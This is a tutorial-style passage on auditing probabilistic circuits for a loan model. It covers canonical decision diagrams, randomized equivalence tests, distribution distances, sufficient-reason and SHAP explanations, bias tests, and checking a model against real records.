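When a developer provides a retrained or compressed circuit, an auditor needs to know whether the findings from the old one still hold. Comparing the two graphs isn't enough, because the products in the loan circuit can be nested in different ways without changing any of its eight probabilities. The auditor can compare all the outputs when there are three yes-or-no variables, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰ records to compare.

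One solution is to convert both circuits to a canonical form, in which each function has exactly one graph. Two circuits that compute the same function then become identical.

### Canonical forms for yes-or-no rules

*Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) gave such a form for rules whose output is yes or no. This form, now called the ordered binary decision diagram, tests one variable at a time, always in the same order, and each outcome leads to another test or to the answer.

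A full tree for the rule "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1" has seven tests. When x₁ and x₂ are equal, the answer is already known, so we can delete the two tests of x₃ that follow. The other two tests of x₃ are identical, so we can merge them, which leaves four tests in total. Bryant proves that deleting pointless tests and merging identical parts until neither is possible always produces the same diagram for a given rule and variable order. It is also the smallest diagram with that order. To compare two such diagrams, a program starts at the roots and follows matching links.

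The guarantee holds only for a fixed order, and the order also affects the diagram's size. Bryant shows that diagrams that compute the digits of a product of two whole numbers grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order.

Sentential decision diagrams, which Adnan Darwiche introduced in 2011, follow a vtree instead of an order. Each step splits the variables into two sets, as the vtree prescribes, and sorts the settings of one set into cases that don't overlap. If the vtree separates x₁ and x₂ from x₃, the majority rule has three cases at the top:

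- If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the answer is yes.
- If exactly one of them is 1, the answer is x₃.
- If neither is 1, the answer is no.

*On the Role of Canonicity in Knowledge Compilation* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2015) explains that such a diagram is unique for a given vtree if it is compressed and treats trivial steps, those with nothing to decide, in a standard way. In a compressed diagram, no two cases at a step lead to the same remaining rule. For example, "only x₁" and "only x₂" both lead to x₃, so they have to form a single case.

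Compression can make a diagram exponentially larger. Suppose a lender has m possible reasons for a decision. Each reason has one flag for whether it applies and another for its verdict, and the first reason that applies determines the decision. Van den Broeck and Darwiche use a rule of this form, together with one irrelevant variable. An uncompressed diagram can keep a separate case for each reason and verdict, and its size grows only as m². Compression merges all the cases that end in yes. If the vtree separates the verdicts from the other flags, the merged case needs a branch for each of the 2ᵐ combinations of verdicts. With 20 reasons, the top step of the uncompressed diagram has 41 cases, while the compressed diagram has more than a million branches.

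In practice, compression usually helps. The table gives the number of cases, over all steps, in diagrams that Van den Broeck and Darwiche built from standard electronic-circuit benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Variables | Uncompressed | Compressed | Compressed, with a search for a better vtree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority | 14 | 384 | 193 | 123 |
| cm138a | 50 | 9,201,336 | 890 | 463 |
| comp | 197 | 205,105 | 4,500 | 2,212 |
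| unreg | 149 | Out of memory | 668,531 | 3,056 |

A program builds these diagrams by repeatedly combining small ones. Without compression, it can't detect when two different-looking pieces represent the same rule, so it repeats work and stores duplicates.

A sentential decision diagram's canonical form is not always its smallest form, as the example with reasons and verdicts shows. In *A canonical generalization of OBDD*, Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose tree decision diagrams, whose canonical form is also the smallest tree decision diagram for a given vtree. A program can find it in polynomial time by merging nodes that the rest of the diagram uses in the same way. But a tree decision diagram needs a separate node for each different rule that can remain after some variables are set, except a rule that always gives no. With the vtree above, it therefore needs at least 2ᵐ − 1 nodes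 for the lender's reasons, while an uncompressed sentential decision diagram needs only about m² cases.

### A canonical form for distributions

*Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014) adds probabilities to the cases, which gives a deterministic, structured-decomposable circuit. Compression now means that no two cases at a step lead to the same distribution over the remaining variables. For a given vtree, each distribution has exactly one compressed circuit of this kind, ignoring parts with zero weight.

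Suppose the developer replaces the loan circuit with the tree from the earlier section on structure. That tree links group to income and income to approval, but does not link group directly to approval. We can convert both models to this form with a vtree that splits off group first and then income. The table compares the resulting percentages.

| Applicants | Loan circuit | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| In group 1, among all applicants | 40.0 | 40.0 |
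| With a stable income, in group 1 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| With a stable income, in group 0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Approved, in group 1 with a stable income | 53.8 | 69.1 |
| Approved, in group 0 with a stable income | 75.4 | 69.1 |
| Approved, in group 1 without a stable income | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| Approved, in group 0 without a stable income | 41.8 | 30.6 |

The comparison also shows where the two models differ. In the tree's version, the approval nodes for the two groups merge because group makes no difference once income is known.

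However, a circuit that is small because of its hidden choices can become enormous in canonical form. For example, a mixture of two profiles over twenty yes-or-no variables needs only 41 numbers. But each combination of the first nineteen variables generally gives different odds between the two profiles, and so a different distribution for the last variable. If the vtree splits off one variable at a time, the canonical form then needs 524,288 nodes for the last variable alone.

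Small errors in the weights can also make the canonical form much larger. Twenty independent variables need only twenty numbers in canonical form. If training mixes in one part in a billion of another set of probabilities, almost none of the branches will match exactly, and the form can grow to over a million numbers. Two retrained circuits that are practically the same may therefore have canonical forms too large to compute.

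### Comparing circuits at a random point

An auditor can also compare two circuits without a canonical form, even if they follow different vtrees. The circuits only need to be smooth and decomposable. The method is easiest to describe for yes-or-no variables.

We write each input node as a formula. If a variable x is 1 with probability 0.2, its input node outputs 0.2x + 0.8(1 − x). This gives the right probability when x is 0 or 1, but we can also evaluate it at other numbers, such as 7. The children of a product node share no variables, so the circuit never multiplies x by itself. The circuit therefore computes a multilinear polynomial, in which no variable has a power above one. Such a polynomial is completely determined by its values on the ordinary records, where every variable is 0 or 1, so two circuits compute the same polynomial exactly when they agree on every record.

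Different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. With one variable, they are two different straight lines, which meet at most once. If we choose the variable's value at random from F possible values, the chance that the polynomials agree is at most 1/F. Each further variable adds at most 1/F, so with n variables the chance is at most n/F. This is a case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

To keep the numbers exact and a fixed size, the computer works in a finite field. It uses the whole numbers from 0 to M − 1, where M is a prime, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by M. A weight such as 0.6, or 3/5, becomes the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. If M is 101, that number is 41, because 5 × 41 is 205, which leaves a remainder of 3.

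We can try the test on the majority rule and a simpler rule, "x₁ is 1 and so is at least one of the others". Their polynomials are

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

At the point (5, 7, 11), with M = 101, the first polynomial gives 3 and the second gives 8, so the rules are different. The difference between the polynomials is (1 − x₁)x₂x₃, which is zero at about 2.9 per cent of the points in this small field, close to the bound of 3/101.

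With 100 variables and M = 2⁶¹ − 1, the test has at most about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of missing a difference. It takes one upward pass through each circuit, and repeating it at a new random point squares the bound. By contrast, comparing the circuits' outputs on a random record would almost always miss a difference that occurs on only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ records.

The calculation has to be exact, and the auditor needs the weights as exact fractions, because rounding could make equal circuits look different or hide a small difference. A difference could also disappear if it were a multiple of M. Choosing M at random from the primes of about this size makes that very unlikely, since there are more than 10¹⁶ of them.

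The test also works for logical circuits if they are deterministic. Otherwise, a record that satisfies two children of an "or" counts twice. Van den Broeck and Darwiche say it is unknown whether deterministic, decomposable logical circuits can be checked for equivalence in polynomial time. The random test doesn't depend on the answer because it allows a tiny chance of error.

When both circuits follow the same vtree, an auditor can avoid even that chance by computing

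Σ(p − q)² = Σp² − 2Σpq + Σq²

where p and q are the two circuits' outputs and the sums run over all records. The total is zero only if the circuits are equal. Each sum on the right requires multiplying two circuits, which Vergari and colleagues show is tractable in this case, with or without determinism.

These tests suit a recompiled circuit, which should compute exactly what it did before. A retrained circuit will almost always fail them, and the size of the difference at a random point doesn't indicate how much the circuits differ on real records.

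### Counting disagreements

A natural way to measure how much two yes-or-no rules differ is to count the inputs for which they give different answers. If both rules are sentential decision diagrams with the same vtree, a program can combine them into a diagram that outputs 1 when their answers differ, then count the inputs that give 1.

The majority rule has three cases for x₁ and x₂, as above. The simpler rule also has three cases. It outputs yes if both are 1, x₃ if only x₁ is 1, and no if x₁ is 0. The program compares every pair of cases that can occur together. The rules agree when both variables are 1, when only x₁ is 1, and when neither is. When only x₂ is 1, the majority rule outputs x₃ and the simpler rule outputs no. They disagree only when x₁ is 0 and the other two variables are 1, which is one of the eight possible inputs.

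The share of applicants on which two rules disagree depends on how common the disputed inputs are, so one input in eight may not mean one applicant in eight. Earlier, max-product assigned applicants to P1 if they had at least two of three features: a stable income, membership of group 0 and an approval. Suppose a compressed version uses the simpler rule, with stable income as x₁. The two versions disagree about approved applicants from group 0 without a stable income, who make up 5.5 per cent of the loan circuit's applicants. For larger rules, a program can calculate this percentage by multiplying the combined diagram by the circuit and summing out all the variables, provided that all the diagrams and the circuit follow the same vtree.

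When two deterministic rules don't share a vtree, the random test can still show that they differ, but counting the inputs on which they disagree can be #P-hard. That count equals the number of inputs that satisfy the first rule, plus the number that satisfy the second, minus twice the number that satisfy both. The first two numbers are easy to compute. But for the earlier pair of circuits built from a logical formula, one grouped by clause and the other by letter, the third is the number of solutions to the formula.

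Sampling gives an estimate in such cases. If the auditor draws 3,000 applicants from the model and the rules agree on all of them, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rules disagree on no more than about 0.1 per cent of applicants.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

For two distributions p and q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over records x drawn from p. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode records from p using a code designed for q. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, and infinite if some record has positive probability under p but zero probability under q.

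Vergari and colleagues break the calculation into a division, a logarithm, a multiplication and a sum. Their rules for these steps make the calculation tractable when both circuits are deterministic and follow the same vtree. Determinism helps here as it did with reciprocals, because a sum with one non-zero term has the same logarithm as that term.

To rank several compressed versions of one circuit, an auditor needs only the compressed versions to be deterministic, though they and the original must still share a vtree. The divergence is the average of log p(x) minus the average of log q(x), and the first average is the same for every version, so it does not affect the ranking.

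With only eight records, we can calculate the divergence from the loan circuit to the tree by adding up the terms. It is only 0.030 bits, but the overall approval gap between groups falls from 30 percentage points in the loan circuit to about 12 in the tree, and the gap among applicants with a stable income disappears. A fairness finding for one circuit may therefore not hold for another, even when the divergence is low, so the auditor should repeat the fairness queries on the new circuit.

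Total variation distance is easier to interpret. For the loan circuit and the tree, it is 0.089, so no event's probability differs between them by more than 8.9 percentage points. But Arnab Bhattacharyya and others proved in 2023 that computing it exactly is #P-hard even for two product distributions, in which all the variables are independent. A circuit for such a distribution can be a single product node over its input nodes. That circuit is smooth, decomposable and deterministic and can follow any vtree, so these properties are not enough to make exact total variation distance tractable.

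The hard part is finding the total probability of the records where p is greater than q. For product distributions, each variable adds a positive or negative amount to log(p(x)/q(x)), and p is greater than q when the total is positive. Counting the combinations of numbers whose total passes a threshold is known to be #P-hard.

The distance is much easier to estimate than to compute exactly, because it equals the average of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)) over records drawn from p. The circuits can quickly draw a record and compute both probabilities. Because the averaged quantity is always between 0 and 1, about 9,600 draws usually give an estimate within 0.01 of the true distance, as with causal effects, regardless of the circuits' vtrees.

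*Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (Pote and Meel, 2021) presents a closeness test for models in which even computing a record's probability may be too hard. The test needs only approximate counting and sampling, and it runs in polynomial time when both are tractable. It correctly decided whether the two distributions were close in all 475 benchmarks, in at most an hour each. As with pruning, findings about small groups still need a separate check.

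### Reading a canonical form

Kisa and colleagues' form is easier for a human to read because it has no unnamed hidden choices. Every weight is a probability given some condition on recorded variables. In their model of students' course choices, for example, one node shows that 40 per cent of students who took Logic also took Probability, and 25 per cent of those took AI. We don't have to guess a label for the node, as we did when we called some applicants "secure" in the loan circuit.

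A named node can still be misleading. The model also implies that, among students who took Logic, taking knowledge representation makes no difference to whether they took Probability. In the enrolment data, 11 of the 24 who took knowledge representation also took Probability, compared with 1 of the 6 who did not. The department's enrolment rules determined the graph, and the training data determined only the weights. The canonical form accurately describes the model, including any incorrect independence assumptions.

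The canonical form also depends on the vtree, which the data can't determine. The earlier section on hidden variables gave three mixtures that produce the same probabilities for group and decision. Once we choose a vtree, all three have the same canonical form. That form splits by group if the vtree puts group on the left, and by decision if it puts the decision there. An auditor who receives only one of these forms should ask for the other before interpreting the order of the branches as the order in which the lender made the decision.

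## Explaining a single decision with a compiled classifier

A refused applicant will probably ask why, and a useful answer names the features that led to the refusal. A probability of approval such as 0.235 doesn't identify those features. To find them, we first have to turn the model's probabilities into decisions.

### From probabilities to a decision rule

Suppose a lender uses the loan circuit to score new applicants by group and income, and approves everyone whose probability of approval reaches a threshold. The four kinds of applicant have probabilities of 0.754, 0.538, 0.418 and 0.235. Each threshold produces a rule that involves no probabilities.

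| Threshold | Who gets a loan | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Everyone with a stable income, and everyone in group 0 | 48% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Everyone with a stable income | 48% | 78% |
| 0.6 | Members of group 0 with a stable income | 0% | 78% |

With two features, we can find the rule by checking every case. With 21 yes-or-no features there are about two million cases, so a program has to build a binary decision diagram without listing them. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, showed how to do this for naive Bayes classifiers, in which each feature value adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds and the decision is yes if the total reaches the threshold. Once the program has tested some of the features, the remaining rule depends only on the running total, so two partial records with the same total can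 share a node. Records with slightly different totals can often share one too, so the program stores with each node the range of totals that lead to the same remaining rule.

In the simplest case, all 21 features count equally and the lender approves anyone with a 1 on at least 11 of them. After ten tests there are 1,024 possible partial records but only 11 possible counts of ones, so the diagram needs only 11 nodes at that stage. An eleventh 1 or an eleventh 0 settles the decision, so the whole diagram needs one node for each combination of 0 to 10 ones and 0 to 10 zeros, 121 in total.

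For n yes-or-no features with arbitrary weights, the diagram's size grows at most like 2^(n/2). Diagrams for real data were often much smaller than their limits. The diagram for one classifier with 36 features and about 100 billion possible records had 59,905 nodes, and a diagram of that size took less than five seconds to build.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) proved in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Their proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each feature is assigned one of the numbers, which is added to a total if the feature is 1 and subtracted if it is 0. Swapping every 0 and 1 reverses the sign of the total, so exactly half the records have a positive total unless some totals are zero, which happens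 only if an equal division exists. Counting the records with a positive total is easy with a decision diagram, so a fast compiler would also solve the division problem quickly. A classifier's probabilities can therefore take one pass to compute even when its decision rule is too large to write down.

### Finding one sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an applicant's feature values that determines the decision regardless of the other features. At a threshold of 0.4, an applicant from group 0 with a stable income has two sufficient reasons for approval, the stable income and membership in group 0.

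Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, find one reason with a greedy search:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, and check whether any values of the free features would change the decision.
3. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

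For the 21-feature majority rule and an applicant with every feature at 1, the search frees the first ten features, because the other 11 still guarantee approval. If it freed another, only ten would be certain to be 1, so it keeps the rest. After 21 checks, it returns the last 11 features as the reason.

The checks are easy if the rule is a deterministic, decomposable logical circuit, a class that includes binary and sentential decision diagrams. Such a circuit makes it easy to count the combinations of k free features that lead to approval. The free features cannot change an approval if the count is 2ᵏ, or a refusal if the count is 0. Without determinism, a decomposable circuit can still be used to check quickly whether any combination leads to approval, but not, in general, whether all of them do. It can therefore be used to explain refusals but not, in general, approvals. Huang and colleagues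 point out that approvals can be explained with a second decomposable circuit that outputs 1 for refusals.

Compiling isn't always necessary. For a naive Bayes classifier, a program can find the worst case one feature at a time, as in the search for discrimination patterns. For a mixture of several profiles, however, finding the worst case can be as hard as finding a maximum cut.

The greedy search does not show how many other reasons there are. In the majority example, any 11 of the 21 features form a sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 sufficient reasons. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take almost six weeks without a break. The order in which the search tries the features determines which reason the applicant sees.

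The order can also affect the reason's length. Shih and colleagues give an example of a university applicant with four favourable features. Good grades and work experience are enough for admission, but so are good grades, a pass in the entrance exam and being a first-time applicant. A search that tries removing work experience first will return the longer reason.

Real classifiers can have fewer reasons, but these may still be long. Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that predicts a US House member's party from 16 votes. The resulting diagram has 630 nodes. The decision for one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Across all the classifier's decisions there were 506 reasons, each containing nine to 13 votes, so every explanation includes more than half of the votes.

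Huang and colleagues also list all the sufficient reasons for a decision and all its contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change to reverse it. Finding each explanation requires solving one logical formula, which is slow in the worst case. In tests on 11 datasets, using decision trees compiled into circuits of at most 484 nodes, listing them all took less than 0.2 seconds for every record. On a dataset with 22 features, the records had eight sufficient reasons on average and 36 at most.

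### Compiling a small neural network

A neural network can also be a yes-or-no rule if its inputs are yes-or-no values and each neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compiled each neuron in such a network separately, then combined the results into a sentential decision diagram. Their networks distinguished between two handwritten digits in black-and-white 16 × 16-pixel images. The networks were tiny, with 49 neurons in the first layer, nine in the second and one at the end.

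| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes in the compiled circuit | Average robustness, all possible images | Average robustness, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 11.77 | 4.47 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 3.62 | 2.61 |

For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels, meaning the network would output 0 whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. The reason was correct, and it was useful because it made no sense as a description of a handwritten 0.

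An image's robustness is the smallest number of pixels that must change to reverse the decision. To average this over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, the program starts with every image that the network classifies as, say, a 1. It counts and removes the images whose classification a single pixel change would reverse. Next, it counts and removes those that are one pixel change away from an image already removed, which have a robustness of 2, and so on. The compiled circuit makes the counting easy, although the repeated steps can take exponential time in the worst case.

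The two networks for telling 1 from 2 have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies are 1.25 percentage points apart, but the first is more than three times as robust on average over all possible images. Almost all of those images are noise, and on test images the first network is only 1.7 times as robust. The less robust network has the smaller circuit, so an auditor who chose it because it was easier to read would have chosen the worse classifier.

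The precision of the weights limits this approach. Shi and colleagues rounded the weights of a single neuron with 256 inputs before compiling it. Its accuracy was about 97.8 per cent with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. The diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and all ten attempts with five digits ran out of memory. Because the compiled neuron has rounded weights, an exact explanation of its decision may be wrong for the original neuron.

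### Complete reasons and biased decisions

An auditor who wants to know whether group affected a decision can't rely on one sufficient reason, since another may give a different impression. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define the complete reason as all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as group, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason includes a protected feature.

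At a threshold of 0.6, the lender refuses an applicant from group 1 with a stable income. The only sufficient reason is membership of group 1, so the decision is biased. At 0.4, the approval of an applicant from group 0 with a stable income is unbiased, because the income is enough by itself. But membership of group 0 is also a sufficient reason, so group must affect the decision for someone. It does for applicants without a stable income, whom the lender approves only if they belong to group 0. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if a sufficient reason for any decision includes a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision about somebody.

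This test detects only direct uses of a protected feature. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule depends on income alone, so no decision counts as biased under this test. Yet the lender approves 48 per cent of group 1 and 78 per cent of group 0. An auditor concerned about that gap still needs the probability queries described earlier.

Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason without listing the sufficient ones. At each test in a decision diagram, their program adds an option that applies when both outcomes of the test would lead to the same decision. It then removes every condition that the applicant doesn't meet. For example, the rule for the 0.4 threshold might test income first:

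S=1, or (S=0 and G=0)

If G=0, the decision is yes whatever the income, so the first step adds "or G=0". For the applicant from group 0 with a stable income, the second step removes the part that requires S=0, which leaves the complete reason, "S=1 or G=0". Without the first step, the program would have missed G=0 as a reason.

Building the resulting circuit takes time proportional to the diagram's size, however many sufficient reasons the circuit represents. To test for bias, the auditor treats all the applicant's unprotected conditions as true and all the protected ones as false. The decision is biased if the circuit then outputs 0.

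A complete reason isn't necessarily easier to read than the classifier. When a majority classifier approves an applicant whose 21 features are all 1, the complete reason is the majority rule itself. If one of the features is protected, it appears in 184,756 of the 352,716 sufficient reasons, but the decision is still unbiased because the other 20 features are enough for approval.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

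Sufficient reasons are often long because they have to hold even for combinations of features that no applicant has. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) instead uses the distribution of the features and relies on two quantities. The same-decision probability is the chance that the decision would stay the same once the remaining features were known. The expected prediction is the classifier's average output over all values of those features, weighted by their probabilities.

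The distribution of the features can greatly affect how long an explanation has to be. In the majority example, an exact reason needs 11 features. If the features are independent fair coins, seven features at 1 give approval a probability of 97 per cent. If applicants instead come from two equally common profiles, and each feature is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first profile and 0.1 in the second, two features at 1 are enough. They make the first profile almost certain and give approval a probability of about 98.8 per cent. A probabilistic circuit can represent this kind of dependence, but a wrong distribution will make an explanation look more reliable than it is.

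Probabilistic reasons are also harder to minimise, because adding features to a set that makes a decision 90 per cent likely can lower that probability, whereas a set that guarantees the decision still does so when features are added. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose two answers match. Both answers are no for 90 per cent of applicants and yes for 2 per cent, and each mismatch occurs in 4 per cent. For an applicant who answered yes twice, the two answers together guarantee approval. If only one is known, the probability of approval is a third, so a greedy search that requires 90 per cent keeps both. But if neither is known, the probability is 92 per cent, so the empty set also meets the requirement, although an applicant given that explanation would learn only that most people are approved. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) distinguishes sets like the pair, from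 which no single feature can be removed, from sets with no smaller alternative.

### SHAP scores

SHAP scores give every feature a number instead of selecting a few features. If an applicant's features are revealed one at a time, the expected prediction can change after each one. A feature's SHAP score is the average change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, over all possible orders.

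Suppose a rule approves everyone with a stable income, and an applicant from group 1 has one. Before we reveal anything about the applicant, the expected prediction is 0.66. If we reveal group first, it falls to 0.48, and revealing income then raises it to 1. If we reveal income first, it rises to 1, and revealing group then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, group scores (−0.18 + 0)/2 = −0.09 and income scores (0.52 + 0.34)/2 = 0.43. Group has a negative score even though the rule never uses it, because members of group 1 are less likely to have a stable income. If we had assumed that group and income were independent, group would have scored 0.

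That assumption also makes the scores much easier to compute. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing the scores takes polynomial time for such circuits, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) states the result for independent features in general. Exponentially many sets of features could come before a given feature, but a set's weight in the average depends only on its size, so each node can store one total per size.

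Computing the scores is #P-hard if the circuit lacks either determinism or decomposability. The scores for a record always add up to the classifier's decision on that record minus its average decision. When all records are equally likely, the average decision is the fraction of records the classifier accepts, so the scores can be used to count the accepted records.

When features depend on each other, SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for a trivial classifier. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing them is NP-hard when the variables follow a naive Bayes distribution and the classifier outputs the class variable. This distribution has a small circuit with all the structural properties described earlier, so, as with total variation distance, having all those properties does not guarantee that the scores are tractable. An auditor can still estimate the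 scores by averaging over random feature orders. If each expected prediction is easy to compute, about 38,000 orders usually give a score to within 0.01.

If the features are independent fair coin flips, each of the majority applicant's 21 features scores 1/42. These equal scores are much easier to read than 352,716 reasons, but they don't show that any 11 of the features would have been enough.

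### Interpretability as computational complexity

These results suggest a way to compare kinds of model without asking anyone to read them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proposes that one class of models is more interpretable than another if questions about its individual decisions have lower computational complexity. Under this definition, linear models and decision trees are both more interpretable than neural networks, assuming P ≠ NP. A finer analysis suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

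The proposal turns a common belief into a claim that one can prove or refute. It also separates questions that the word "interpretable" covers. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) recounts that finding the smallest set of changes that would reverse a decision takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-hard for a neural network. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is already NP-hard for a tree, and researchers believe it is even harder for a neural network. The ranking of models can depend on the question, and linear models and trees have no clear order.

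*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines decision trees, lists and sets of rules, and combinations of them. Some explanations are prohibitively hard to compute even for these supposedly interpretable models, while others can be computed efficiently under suitable conditions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models.

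An explanation that is easy to compute may still be impossible to read. The majority diagram has only 121 nodes and produces a reason in 21 checks, but that reason lists 11 features and is one of hundreds of thousands that are equally good. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) acknowledges that formal explanations often exceed human cognitive limits, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* repeats the criticism that they can be too large or uninformative. A person could explain the same decision by saying that the lender requires 11 favourable features and the applicant has 21, but none of the methods above produces that explanation.

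Complexity also describes how difficulty grows across a whole class of models, so it can mislead an auditor who has one particular model. Neural networks rank below decision trees, but one of Shi and colleagues' networks compiled into 203 nodes, while a decision tree can have a million. The auditor can measure how long that model's explanations take to compute and how many features they list.

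## Testing an exact model against the world

A sufficient reason or an approval rate computed exactly from a circuit can still be wrong about real applicants. No calculation inside the circuit can rule this out, so the auditor has to compare the circuit with applicants' records.

### An exact answer that is wrong

Suppose A and B are fair coin flips and C is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a rule called exclusive-or. Only four of the eight combinations can occur, each with probability 1/4. Any two of the variables are independent, so the version of LearnSPN that Vergari and colleagues describe will usually find no link. It then returns one product node over three input nodes, each a fair coin, and this circuit gives

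P(C=1 | A=1, B=1) = 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5

The calculation involves no approximation, but the true probability is 0.

The circuit gives each of the four possible records a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/4, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is log₂ 2, or one bit. More data would not help, because each pair of variables is independent. The learning method is at fault, since a small circuit can represent the rule with a sum node that branches on A, with one child for when C equals B and another for when they differ.

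### Errors about small groups

As with pruning, a small overall error can hide a large one about a small group, because a conditional probability divides any error by the group's share of the population. Let N be the true probability that an applicant belongs to the group and gets a loan, and let D be the true probability of belonging to the group. The circuit gives N + u and D + v instead, where neither error is larger than δ. Its approval rate for the group is r = (N + u)/(D + v), and rearranging this gives

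r − N/D = (u − r·v)/D

Since r is at most 1, the approval rate can be off by at most 2δ/D. With δ = 0.01 and a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants, the limit is 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A circuit can reach this limit if the true values of N and D are 0.03 and 0.05 and it gives 0.04 for both. The true approval rate is then 60 per cent, and the circuit's is 100 per cent.

That circuit is off by 0.02 on the group's refused applicants. If the circuit's probability for every event is within δ of the truth, an error that large cannot occur, and the limit falls to δ/D, or 0.2 in this example. For group 1 in the loan circuit, which makes up 40 per cent of applicants, the limit is 0.025. For a group as small as the one in the worst COMPAS pattern, which is 0.02 per cent of the population, the formula gives 50, which offers no protection. To guarantee that group's approval rate to within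 10 percentage points, δ would have to be 0.00002.

### What held-out likelihood measures

Developers usually report how well a circuit fits held-out records, which they kept out of training. In the long run, the average loss on such records, in bits, equals

entropy of the true distribution + divergence of the circuit from the truth

In the exclusive-or example, the loss is 3 bits: 2 bits of entropy and 1 bit of divergence. The same circuit would also score 3 bits on three independent fair coins, whose distribution it would match exactly. The auditor could estimate the entropy by counting when there are only eight possible records, but counting no longer works with 100 yes-or-no variables, because almost every record in a file may be unique.

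The unknown entropy cancels when we compare two models on the same records, so if another model scores better, the circuit's divergence from the true distribution is at least the difference between their scores. On the ImageNet32 photographs, the Monarch circuit needed 4.62 bits per colour value and the best neural model needed 3.72. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the circuit's divergence is at least about 2,765 bits per image, apart from sampling error. The comparison doesn't set a maximum, because the best available model may also be far from the true distribution.

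Even if the divergence were known, it would have to be tiny to ensure accurate answers about a small group. Pinsker's inequality limits the error in any event's probability to about √(0.35·d) when the divergence is d bits. To guarantee an error within the δ of 0.01 used above, d would have to be below 0.0003 bits.

### Comparing the circuit with observed rates

The auditor can check specific answers directly. The loan circuit gives an approval rate of 0.38 for group 1. Suppose the lender's new files contain 400 applicants from this group and show 124 approvals, a rate of 0.31. If the circuit were right, the standard error of the observed rate would be

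√(0.38 × 0.62 / 400) = 0.024

The gap of 0.07 is about three standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 250 samples.

The records should be new, because training adjusts the weights to fit the old ones. They should also come from the population on which the lender will use the model. An auditor who checks 1,000 rates this way should expect about four gaps of this size even if the circuit is perfect. The auditor would have to ignore gaps below about 4.1 standard errors to keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent.

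Small groups are again the hardest to protect. With only 20 applicants from group 1, the standard error would be 0.11, so the auditor could miss a gap of 20 points. To find 400 members of a group that makes up 0.02 per cent of the population, the auditor would need about two million records.

Checking rates for single variables and pairs would miss the exclusive-or error, since the circuit gets all of those rates right. Checking all three variables together finds it quickly. Under the circuit, a record obeys the rule half the time, so the chance that 30 records in a row obey it is less than one in a billion. That evidence remains convincing even after a search through all 161,700 sets of three among 100 variables. But a similar rule can involve many more variables. If the first 19 of 20 flags are coin flips and the last shows whether an odd number of them are 1, any 19 of the flags are independent,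 and only a check of all 20 can reveal the rule.

One can also train a classifier to tell real records from an equal number drawn from the circuit. If it classifies a share *a* of fresh records correctly, the total variation distance between the circuit and the true distribution is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. In the exclusive-or example, the best classifier would be right 75 per cent of the time, so the bound would equal the true distance of 0.5. A classifier's failure is only weak evidence that the circuit is accurate, because a better classifier might succeed.

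### Overfitting

A circuit can match its training records too closely. With 1,000 records, for example, a sum node could have a child that models only one unusual record, with a weight of 0.001. This improves the fit to the training data but is unlikely to help with new applicants.

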